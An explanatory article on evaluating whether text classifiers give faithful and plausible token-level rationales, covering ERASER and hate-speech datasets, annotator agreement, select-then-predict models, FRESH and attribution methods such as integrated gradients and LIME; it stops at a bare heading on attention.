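# Evaluating whether text classifiers supply token-level evidence for their predictions

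## What it means for a classifier to give token-level evidence

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text a label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier labels film reviews positive or negative. Other classifiers label online comments as toxic or harmless, or court cases as violations or non-violations of a right. Most classifiers first split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and then compute a probability for each label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

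Some systems return the input words that support a label along with the label itself. A set of input tokens offered as evidence for a label is called a rationale, whether a person or a system selected them. A rationale in this sense is always an extract from the input, so a sentence composed afterwards, such as "the reviewer liked the cast", is a different kind of explanation.

Systems supply rationales in two forms. With hard selection, the system decides whether each token belongs to the rationale. With soft scores, it gives each token a number for its importance. An evaluator can turn soft scores into a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring tokens or all tokens above a cut-off, but different cut-offs can give different rationales from the same scores.

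### Why anyone wants the tokens

Hospitals can use token-level evidence to check medical codes. They record diagnoses and procedures as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and, as *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) explains, a patient's codes together with the main diagnosis determine how much the hospital is owed. A coder given only a suggested code has to search the record to check it. *MKE-Coder* (2025), which describes a coding system for Chinese medical records, counts evidence as fully supporting a code when the coder can accept the code without reviewing the whole record. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola also had medicine in mind when they wrote in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) that "prediction without justification has limited applicability".

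People also want token-level evidence so that they can find faults in the classifier. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that gives every word one weight, to sentences from film reviews. The word "spielberg" received a large positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal counted more heavily towards a negative label than "failure" did. Neither name expresses a judgement of the film under review. Relying on Spielberg's name doesn't reduce accuracy while his films keep getting good reviews, but it causes errors when he makes a bad one. Wang and Culotta describe a more harmful example in toxicity detection, where the names of ethnic groups can push a harmless comment towards the toxic label because those groups are often the targets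 of harassment. A reliable list of the tokens behind each prediction would let people find such problems before they cause harm.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The coder and the person debugging the classifier need different things from a rationale. Plausibility is how well a rationale agrees with what people consider good evidence for the label. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier relied on for its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took both terms from earlier work and criticized many researchers for conflating them or not saying which one they were measuring. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines the two in much the same way for today's language models.

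The word that most affects a classifier's prediction may not be the word that gives a reader the best evidence for it. For example, a hypothetical classifier scores the review "Spielberg directs and the acting is superb" by adding up word weights of 3.0 for "Spielberg", 0.2 for "superb" and zero for everything else. The logistic function turns the total of 3.2 into a probability of 0.96 that the review is positive. Removing "superb" lowers the probability only to 0.95, while removing "Spielberg" lowers it to 0.55.

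Suppose the system highlights "superb". This rationale is plausible, because any reader would accept the word as evidence of a positive review, but it is unfaithful, because the word made almost no difference to the prediction. A rationale that highlighted "Spielberg" would be faithful but implausible, since it would look like a mistake to most readers. It would still be far more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on next year's films.

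Real classifiers do pick up names in this way. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained a GPT-2-based sentiment classifier on film reviews. They had planted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, swapping the "negative" actor into positive test reviews reduced accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and swapping the "positive" actor into negative ones reduced it from 70% to 33%. When 1% contained a planted name, the classifier got every review with a mismatched actor wrong.

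Those names were perfect predictors by design, however, and a word that merely correlates with a label in the training data may not affect the classifier's predictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds surface patterns associated with a label, edits them out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for that label falls. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, this test confirmed nine of ten suspect patterns for the model BERT but only six for its close relative RoBERTa. For sentiment it confirmed none. A language model proposed the candidate patterns, so any shortcut it missed would not have been tested. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every sentiment classifier relies on shortcuts such as the name "Spielberg". Finding such reliance in a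 neural network requires testing, whereas a logistic regression shows it directly in its weights.

Faithfulness without plausibility also occurs outside toy cases. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and extracted rationales for its predictions with two methods. The rationales scored well on tests of faithfulness. For ten cases, one legal expert marked the evidence, and a second judged whether that evidence and the extracted rationales each supported a violation and were sufficient to deduce one. The extracted rationales differed substantially from the lawyers' reasons. Ten cases make a small sample, but the finding suggests that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a lawyer could use the output.

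How much each property matters depends on the use. A medical coder can compare the highlighted passage with the suggested code. If the passage documents the diagnosis, the record supports the code, however the classifier arrived at it. A judge looking at a prediction that a defendant will reoffend is in a worse position, because the judge may take the highlighted words for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right.

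Asking people whether a rationale looks right therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using correct labels in a faithfulness test, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and a faithful rationale for a wrong prediction may well look bad to a human reader. Finally, they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any rationale simplifies what the classifier did, so a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given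 task or kind of input.

### From training data to benchmark

Rationales entered text classification as a teaching aid. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that a person who labels a review has already found the evidence for the label and might as well highlight it. One of the three marked 1,800 film reviews, with between eight and nine phrases in the average review. For every marked phrase the team made a contrast example, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. With $x$ for the word features of the review, $v$ for those of the copy, $w$ for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the label (+1 or −1), the requirement is

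$$y \, w \cdot (x - v) \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the margin by which confidence should drop. The training procedure could violate the requirement at a cost. Accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for three of the four annotators the team timed, highlighting only about doubled the work.

In a side experiment in the same work, a classifier trained only on the phrases annotators had highlighted as rationales did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. The unmarked text evidently held a good deal of useful information, so a classifier may base a label on sound statistical evidence that no annotator would think to highlight.

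Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, looked more closely at the people doing the marking. They tagged each token as inside or outside the rationale, which is a hard selection, and chose the parameters to make both the labels and the tags probable:

$$\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the model has two factors. The first is an ordinary classifier with weights $\theta$ that predicts label $y_i$ from text $x_i$. The second predicts the highlighting $r_i$ from those weights and from $\phi$, which describes one annotator's habits. Some annotators highlight more than others, and some include words that carry no evidence because they prefer not to end a highlight in the middle of a phrase. Human highlights therefore reflect the annotator's style as well as the evidence, so a system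 that doesn't match them exactly may not have missed anything important.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues trained a system to select tokens itself, using only labels. The training favored selections that were short but still sufficient for the prediction. The researchers now used people's marks only to check the system's selections.

By the end of the decade, researchers were building such systems on different datasets and scoring them in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning; DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format and proposed common metrics for agreement with the human marks and for faithfulness. One of the faithfulness metrics reuses the contrast examples of 2007 for a new purpose. The evaluator deletes the words that the system selected and checks whether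 the classifier becomes less confident.

"We do not view the 'correct' metrics to use as settled", DeYoung and colleagues wrote of their ERASER benchmark, and this was part of the reason they released the test data publicly. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and they preferred "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to privilege any one metric. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Disagreeing Rationales* that evaluations of explainable hate-speech detection now commonly follow ERASER. They also have doubts about the human rationales used for comparison, since annotators who agree on a label often highlight different words, and a majority vote over the tokens hides the disagreement.

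### A ten-token example

We can work through the main measures by hand using a short invented review: "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." The final full stop counts as a token. The classifier predicts positive, and a human annotator has highlighted "acting is superb".

| Position | Token | In the human rationale | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | no | below 0.1 |
| 2 | plot | no | below 0.1 |
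| 3 | drags | no | 0.6 |
| 4 | but | no | below 0.1 |
| 5 | the | no | below 0.1 |
| 6 | acting | yes | 0.5 |
| 7 | is | yes | 0.2 |
| 8 | superb | yes | 0.9 |
| 9 | throughout | no | 0.3 |
| 10 | . | no | below 0.1 |

The human rationale has three tokens. The three tokens with the highest soft scores are "superb", "drags" and "acting", so the system's rationale has "drags" where the annotator's has "is". Including "drags" matters more than omitting "is", which the annotator probably included only to keep the phrase whole and which few readers would miss. "Drags" is a complaint about the film, and most people would reject it as evidence for a positive label.

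That refusal counts against the rationale's plausibility. The table cannot show whether the rationale is faithful, because the scores are themselves claims about the classifier. A score of 0.6 for "drags" could be accurate if the word strongly affected the prediction. Since the scores are unsigned, the word may have lowered the probability of a positive label.

An evaluator first chooses texts in which people have marked the evidence, then gets a label and a set of selected or scored tokens from the classifier for each text. The evaluator measures plausibility by comparing those tokens with the human marks, and tests faithfulness by removing or isolating the tokens to see how the prediction changes. The evaluator then has to check the tests themselves, for example on classifiers with planted shortcuts, because texts with words missing are unlike the ones the classifier learned from, and some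 systems can score well without giving any evidence. If people will rely on the highlighted words, the evaluator finally tests whether the words help them.

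## Choosing texts in which people have marked the evidence

The choice of texts limits what an evaluation can measure. If people marked whole sentences, the evaluation cannot test whether a system found the right words. If they stopped once they had marked enough to justify the label, a system loses points for finding other good evidence. The seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues put into one format for ERASER differ in how finely and how completely people marked the evidence, and their average text lengths differ by a factor of about 300.

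| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Examples | Average tokens per text | Human marks (average length) | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial report shows that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,889 | 4,761 | Long spans (39 tokens) | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article is yes or no | 10,661 | 3,583 | Passages (110 tokens) | 6.6% |
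| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | Phrases (8 tokens) | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | Sentences (31 tokens) | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,091 | 303 | Sentences (22 tokens) | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 10,917 | 28 | Words and phrases (7 tokens) | 26.6% |
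| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,939 | 16 | Words (2 tokens) | 27.3% |

The last two columns describe the training portions, and the e-SNLI average counts the two sentences of each pair separately.

Movie Reviews is the only one of the seven in which the classifier labels a single text. In the other six, it relates two texts, such as a claim and an article. Highlighting suits these tasks less well because the label depends on how the words relate. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives the example of three annotators who highlighted the same two words, "simile" and "metaphor", but chose three different labels.

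Some marks originally served another purpose. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note that MultiRC's creators collected its marks to check that answering each question required several sentences.

### Enough evidence or all of it

A reviewer who hates a film usually says so several times, but an annotator who has to justify the label "negative" can mark just one of those phrases. The mark is sufficient if a reader who saw only that phrase would choose the same label. Exhaustive marks, which much of the literature calls comprehensive, cover all the evidence for the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that a valid rationale must be sufficient but need not be exhaustive. For example, if "great" occurs twice in a review, highlighting it once is enough to justify the label, even though the classifier may have used the other occurrence.

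Whether people marked all the evidence or only some of it affects the scores. Precision is the share of the system's tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of the human-marked tokens that the system selected, and token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the validation portion of Movie Reviews, the original marks cover 7.45% of the text, while exhaustive marks on 50 reviews cover 19.10%. In a review of average length, these percentages correspond to about 58 and 148 tokens, respectively.

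Suppose the 58 tokens all lie within the 148. A system that selects exactly the 148 has found all the evidence, but its precision against the original marks is 58/148, or 0.39, and its token F1 is 0.56. Another system might select 58 tokens of good evidence that the original annotator left unmarked. Its recall would be zero against the original marks and 0.39 against the exhaustive ones. Only the second figure measures how much of the evidence it found, so recall is a poor guide unless the annotators tried to mark everything.

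DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in documents from three of the test sets. Two fluent English speakers marked all 200 test reviews in Movie Reviews, taking about five minutes per review. Three crowd workers marked each of 199 BoolQ documents. Four medical professionals divided 125 Evidence Inference documents between them and spent an average of 31 minutes on each. In the Evidence Inference validation data, exhaustive marking raised the marked share of the text from 1.38% to 4.47%.

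They treated the marks in the other four datasets as already more or less exhaustive, which is open to dispute. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expected the FEVER marks to miss relevant evidence because each is a single continuous stretch of text. Wiegreffe and Marasović raise a similar objection about e-SNLI. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, wanted a full justification only when one sentence followed from the other. For contradictory and neutral pairs, they accepted an explanation that gave a single reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that it is easy to guess wrongly from a general description whether marks are exhaustive, and they urge researchers to publish the annotators' instructions word for word.

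### How far annotators agree

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had marked as many tokens as they did, but at random. Suppose one annotator marks "acting is superb" in the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." again, and another marks only "superb". They agree on eight of the ten tokens, so $p_o$ is 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so kappa is 0.14/0.34, or 0.41. The token F1 between them is 0.5. Both scores are low even though the annotators agree about the film and about the word that matters most.

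DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement for ERASER.

| Dataset | Kappa | Token F1 | Documents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 | Each of three crowd workers with the majority vote |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 | Research team with existing marks |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 | Each of two hired annotators with the majority vote |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 | Research team with existing marks |
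| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators with the majority vote |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 | Research team with existing marks |

Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one professional marked each document. The highest figure, for FEVER, comes from the fewest documents. If its ±0.196 is a standard deviation across documents, the average is uncertain by about ±0.08.

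Comparing annotators with a majority vote also overstates their agreement, because each person's own marks count towards the majority. With two annotators, the majority presumably consists of the tokens that both marked, which would explain why recall for Movie Reviews is 0.989 while precision is 0.693. If so, the two annotators would score about 0.69 against each other, rather than 0.80.

These figures give a rough idea of what to expect from a system. A token F1 of 0.60 would be about level with a typical annotator on BoolQ, but well below one on FEVER. A system can score above the human figure by learning the annotators' shared habits, such as where they end a phrase, and so matching the majority better than any one annotator does. A small gain above the human figure is therefore not a reliable sign of better evidence.

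*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* cites a 2022 sentiment study in which Krippendorff's alpha was close to 1 for the labels but only 0.3 for the highlights. This measure of agreement resembles kappa but allows any number of annotators. To choose how to score a system when annotators disagree, an evaluator needs each person's marks. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the re-marked Movie Reviews and BoolQ among the datasets whose creators collected several sets of marks per text but released only one.

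### Marks that give away the label

Camburu and colleagues showed their annotators the correct label along with the two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise if the hypothesis followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues believed these highlighting rules put annotators in the right frame of mind, and also used them to filter out incorrect explanations.

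As a side effect, the position of the marks reveals much of the label. Marks in the hypothesis alone mean that the pair is neutral, because both other labels require a mark in the premise. Marks in the premise alone mean that the hypothesis follows, and marks in both sentences rule out neutral. If the three labels were equally common, a program given only the positions of the marks could reach an accuracy of at least two thirds by identifying every neutral pair and guessing between the other two labels for the rest.

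The number of marked tokens can also be a clue to the label. Carton, Rathore and Tan found that annotators had marked close to 40% of the tokens when the premise entailed the hypothesis and 16% when the pair was neutral. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, then trained a BERT classifier on full texts and on texts cut down to the human-marked words. Given only the marked words of e-SNLI, the classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy, which they thought was "probably due to label leakage". That accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the marked words carry the evidence. Trained systems can also convey a label through their choice of tokens, even where the annotation rules are sound.

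Labels that rest on the absence of something cause a similar problem. In WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks, the highlights cover 35% of the average attacking comment and under 5% of the average harmless one. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that nobody can highlight an absence, and they advise checking whether highlighting can explain each label at all. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes one remedy, dropping the neutral class from a dataset of tweets because it had no rationales. This makes the rationale scores easier to interpret but gives the classifier an easier task than it would face in use.

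### Datasets since ERASER

Much of the later work concerns abusive language. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. When most chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers, not always the ones who had chosen the label, highlighted the words that justified it. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23.4. Normal posts have no marks, which leaves 11,415 posts with rationales. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for these rationales.

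Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words from existing lists of abusive terms, and a few words account for many of the marks. The three most common content words in the hateful rationales occur in 30% of hateful posts, and the three most common in the offensive rationales occur in 47% of offensive posts. A system that only highlighted words from a short list of slurs might therefore match the human marks quite well, so an evaluator should score such a list as a baseline.

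The labels need checking too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and found 335 of the labels problematic. Because they reviewed only those posts, they could not have found problematic labels that matched the classifier's predictions.

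HateBRXplain is smaller than HateXplain, and its annotators agreed more. It contains 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, and two experts marked the evidence with an alpha of 0.62, according to Muscato and colleagues. The average overlap between annotators, the intersection of their marks divided by the union, was 0.67, against 0.35 for HateXplain. For a single pair of annotators, those overlaps would correspond to token F1 scores of about 0.80 and 0.52. The same system could therefore score much higher on HateBRXplain without being better at finding evidence. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) adds moral rationales to the same comments.

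The organizers of SemEval-2021 Toxic Spans, a research competition, supplied 10,629 posts, including a test set of 2,000 (*MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, 2021). Every post is toxic, so the data cannot test whether a classifier can tell toxic posts from non-toxic ones. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that this was fixed by adding non-toxic comments from the collection the posts came from. Of the toxic posts, 6.1% have no marked span.

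Newer datasets vary in how well they suit token-level scoring. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), students marked toxic spans with an agreement (alpha) of 0.55, but this gives partial credit for overlapping marks and so isn't directly comparable with HateXplain's 0.49. The students marked either individual words or the entire sentence, which makes the data a poor test of whether a system finds the right phrase. *MUTEX* (2026) has word-level marks on Urdu text with an agreement (kappa) of 0.82, and settled the remaining disagreements in a further round. *X-MuTeST*, by Koppula, Chirra and colleagues, provides word-level rationales for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. The additional languages matter because in 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of only one non-English dataset of explanations.

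### Public test sets

The public ERASER test sets include the human marks, although DeYoung and colleagues planned to collect more for hidden tests. Web text used to train language models since the sets' release may include the examples, labels and marks. It is reasonable to suspect this of any large current model, though outsiders can rarely confirm it without access to the training data. The film reviews have been public since at least 2004, and BoolQ and FEVER use Wikipedia articles.

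A model that had memorized the marks would agree with people without being better at finding evidence. Memorized labels could also distort tests that delete words, because a model that recognizes a review from the remaining words may stay confident after the evidence is deleted. The risk is lower for a small classifier that the evaluator trains only on the training portion.

Adding new marks to old texts solves only part of the problem, because a model may already know the texts' labels even if it has never seen the marks. The comments in HateBRXplain, for example, date from 2019. Marking new texts is safer and need not cost much. At five minutes a review and the $8.50 an hour that DeYoung and colleagues paid, two annotators could exhaustively mark 200 new film reviews for about $280. Specialist texts cost more to mark, at about $13 for each Evidence Inference document.

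### Matching the dataset to the evaluation

For a classifier that labels single texts, the best starting point in ERASER is the 200 re-marked test reviews in Movie Reviews, because annotators marked all the evidence in them phrase by phrase, and reviews with either label contain evidence to mark. The reviews' length is a drawback for models such as BERT, which accepts 512 tokens at a time. FEVER and MultiRC suit systems that select sentences. e-SNLI has thousands of test pairs, each with three sets of marks, so it is useful for comparing methods on short inputs if the evaluator reports results for each label separately. HateXplain is better for studying disagreement between annotators than for ranking systems with close scores.

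An evaluator can report recall only if the annotators tried to mark all the evidence. The highlighting rules should be the same for every label, and the annotators should have chosen the label themselves or at least agreed with it. For a large language model, texts written after its training data was collected are better than any famous benchmark. If no existing dataset resembles the texts the classifier will handle in use, a hundred of those texts, carefully marked by two people, will probably be more informative than thousands of film reviews.

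## Getting a label and its supporting tokens from a classifier

An evaluator can get a label and its supporting tokens in two ways. A select-then-predict model picks tokens first and predicts the label from those tokens alone. Post-hoc attribution takes a trained classifier and scores each input token by its importance to the prediction. Only post-hoc attribution can explain a classifier already in use, because a select-then-predict model would replace it.

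### Selecting first, then predicting

The system that Lei and colleagues built in 2016 has two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the text $x$ and gives each token a probability of selection. It then draws a mask $z$, which has a 1 for every token it keeps and a 0 for every token it drops. The predictor receives only the kept tokens and outputs $\text{enc}(z, x)$. Both parts learn together from the correct outputs $y$, by minimizing the average over possible masks of

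$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for each kept token, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ for each switch between keeping and dropping. In the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout .", selecting "acting is superb" adds a penalty of $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, because the mask switches on once and off once. Selecting "drags", "acting" and "superb" adds $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$. Without the last two terms, the selector could keep the whole text and the system would be an ordinary classifier.

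Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. In another 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. For appearance, 96% of the words that the selector kept came from sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 81% for a baseline that kept a similar share of words by attention weight. The test was lenient because any word in a marked sentence counted as correct, even "the".

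Such a system is difficult to train. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a slight change in each parameter affects the loss. But a slight change in the selector's probabilities usually leaves a sampled mask unchanged and occasionally adds or removes a whole token, so the mask provides no usable gradient. Averaging the loss over every possible mask would avoid sampling, but a text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ masks, which is 1,024 for the ten-token review and about $10^{233}$ for a film review of average length in ERASER.

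Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient by a method called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z,x,y)]}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The selector draws a few masks, and training makes the expensive ones less probable relative to the cheap ones. Only the total cost of each mask enters the estimate, so a few samples say little about which token was responsible. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, ran a BERT-based version five times on short sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. The macro F1 for the labels, which averages the F1 scores of the separate labels, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The system also tended to select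 either everything or nothing.

A differentiable relaxation replaces the yes-or-no draw with one that has usable gradients. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each token and transform it in three steps:

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

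The selector sets $a$ and $b$ for each token, and $h$ is the token's mask value. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, a random draw $u$ of 0.1 gives a mask value of exactly 0, a draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. Since $u$ doesn't depend on the selector, gradients can pass through $a$ and $b$. On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues reported 89.8% precision for palate, up from 80.5% for their own version of the 2016 system. The drawback is that some tokens reach the predictor with mask values between 0 and 1. Bastings and colleagues counted every token with a nonzero value as selected.

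In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) use a strict 0-or-1 mask for the prediction and substitute the gradient of a soft mask during training. They also describe a "chicken and egg" problem, in which the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which tokens help, but the predictor needs good selections to become competent. To address this, they train a small system to also imitate the selections and predictions of a larger, already trained one, which improved the small systems' label predictions on film reviews.

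### Training the parts separately

A two-stage pipeline avoids joint training. DeYoung and colleagues trained one model to recognize the sentences that people had marked and another to predict the label from marked sentences. Both stages use ordinary supervised learning, but people must mark the training texts, and this version could select only whole sentences.

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the need for human marks with a method called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute an importance score for each token. A simple rule, such as keeping the top 20%, then selects tokens by score. They train a separate selector to reproduce these selections, then train a new classifier on the selected tokens alone. In their experiments, the trained selector did no better than applying the rule directly,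 so an evaluator can leave it out unless some human marks are available for its training.

The new classifier predicts labels somewhat less well than one that reads the whole text. The table gives macro F1 for the best variant of each method, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
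| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH lowers the score by 9 points on SST and by 1 to 5 points on the other datasets. SST sentences average 17 tokens, so keeping 20% leaves the classifier with three or four words. These figures slightly understate the drop because they come from whichever of FRESH's four variants had the best test score, which partly reflects luck.

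The rationale in FRESH is for the new classifier's prediction. The original classifier only supplies the scores used to select the text, and these need not be faithful to its own predictions. The new classifier sees only the selected text, although the selection can still convey the label through something other than the meaning of the words. FRESH is therefore a good choice for someone who can replace a classifier, but it cannot explain a decision the original has already made.

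### One model for both outputs

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, wanted to keep the accuracy of a classifier that reads the full text. Their single model outputs a label and, for each possible label $c$, a mask $m^c$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every token. To train the masks, they blend the token vectors $x$ with an uninformative filler $b$ in two complementary ways:

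$$x^c = m^c x + (1 - m^c)\, b, \qquad \bar{x}^c = (1 - m^c)\, x + m^c b$$

The same model then classifies both blends. Training favors masks for which the model still predicts the correct label from $x^c$ but gives that label a low probability from $\bar{x}^c$. Because the blending is gradual, the method needs no sampling. Brinner and Zarrieß never train the model to classify the blends better, so the masks must fit the classifier and cannot change it. Each word's score can also raise or lower its neighbors' scores, which produces longer spans that look more like human highlighting.

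On the 200 test reviews of Movie Reviews, the model reached a label F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for a system of the 2016 type. The gain over the ordinary classifier is about two reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. On abstracts about invasive species, the three scored 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753, respectively. The model's masks also matched human marks more closely, token by token, than those of any other method trained without human marks.

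Removing the tokens with the highest mask values lowered the label's probability more than removing the top tokens of any competing method. The training rewards almost exactly that outcome, which makes the result less impressive. On the abstracts, several competitors did better when the model had to predict from the top tokens alone. The model also predicts the label from the full text, so unlike a true select-then-predict system, it cannot guarantee that the unselected words did not affect the label.

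### Scoring the tokens of a finished classifier

Attention weights are the cheapest scores to obtain, since many networks compute them anyway. Such a network turns each token into a vector $h_t$ and combines the vectors in a weighted average:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $s_t$ is a learned relevance score and $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight. Transformers such as BERT have many sets of attention weights because each layer contains several attention units, called heads. An evaluator has to choose among these sets or combine them. For FRESH, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues used the second-to-last layer and averaged the weights over its heads.

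Gradient methods measure how sensitive the probability is to a small change in a token's input value, $g_t = |\partial p / \partial x_t|$. The toy classifier gives "Spielberg" a weight of 3.0 and "superb" a weight of 0.2, and their gradients are 0.113 and 0.008. The gradients rank the two words correctly but understate the effect of "Spielberg", since deleting it lowers the probability by 0.41. This happens because the logistic curve is almost flat near the predicted probability of 0.96.

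Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a text with no words, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

$F$ is the classifier's probability for the label. In the example, "Spielberg" receives 0.43 and "superb" 0.03. Together, these scores account for the whole rise in $F$ from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.96. A different baseline would give different scores.

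LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, collects the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts those probabilities from the remaining words. Copies closer to the original usually count for more, and the linear model's coefficients become the scores. The toy review has only four possible copies, if we ignore words with zero weight. Their probabilities are 0.96 with both words, 0.95 with "Spielberg" alone, 0.55 with "superb" alone and 0.50 with neither. A linear fit that counts them equally again gives 0.43 for "Spielberg" and 0.03 for "superb". On longer texts LIME can try only a small sample of the possible copies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the resulting instability as a weakness. An evaluator should run LIME with several random seeds and report how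 much the scores vary.

### The dispute over attention

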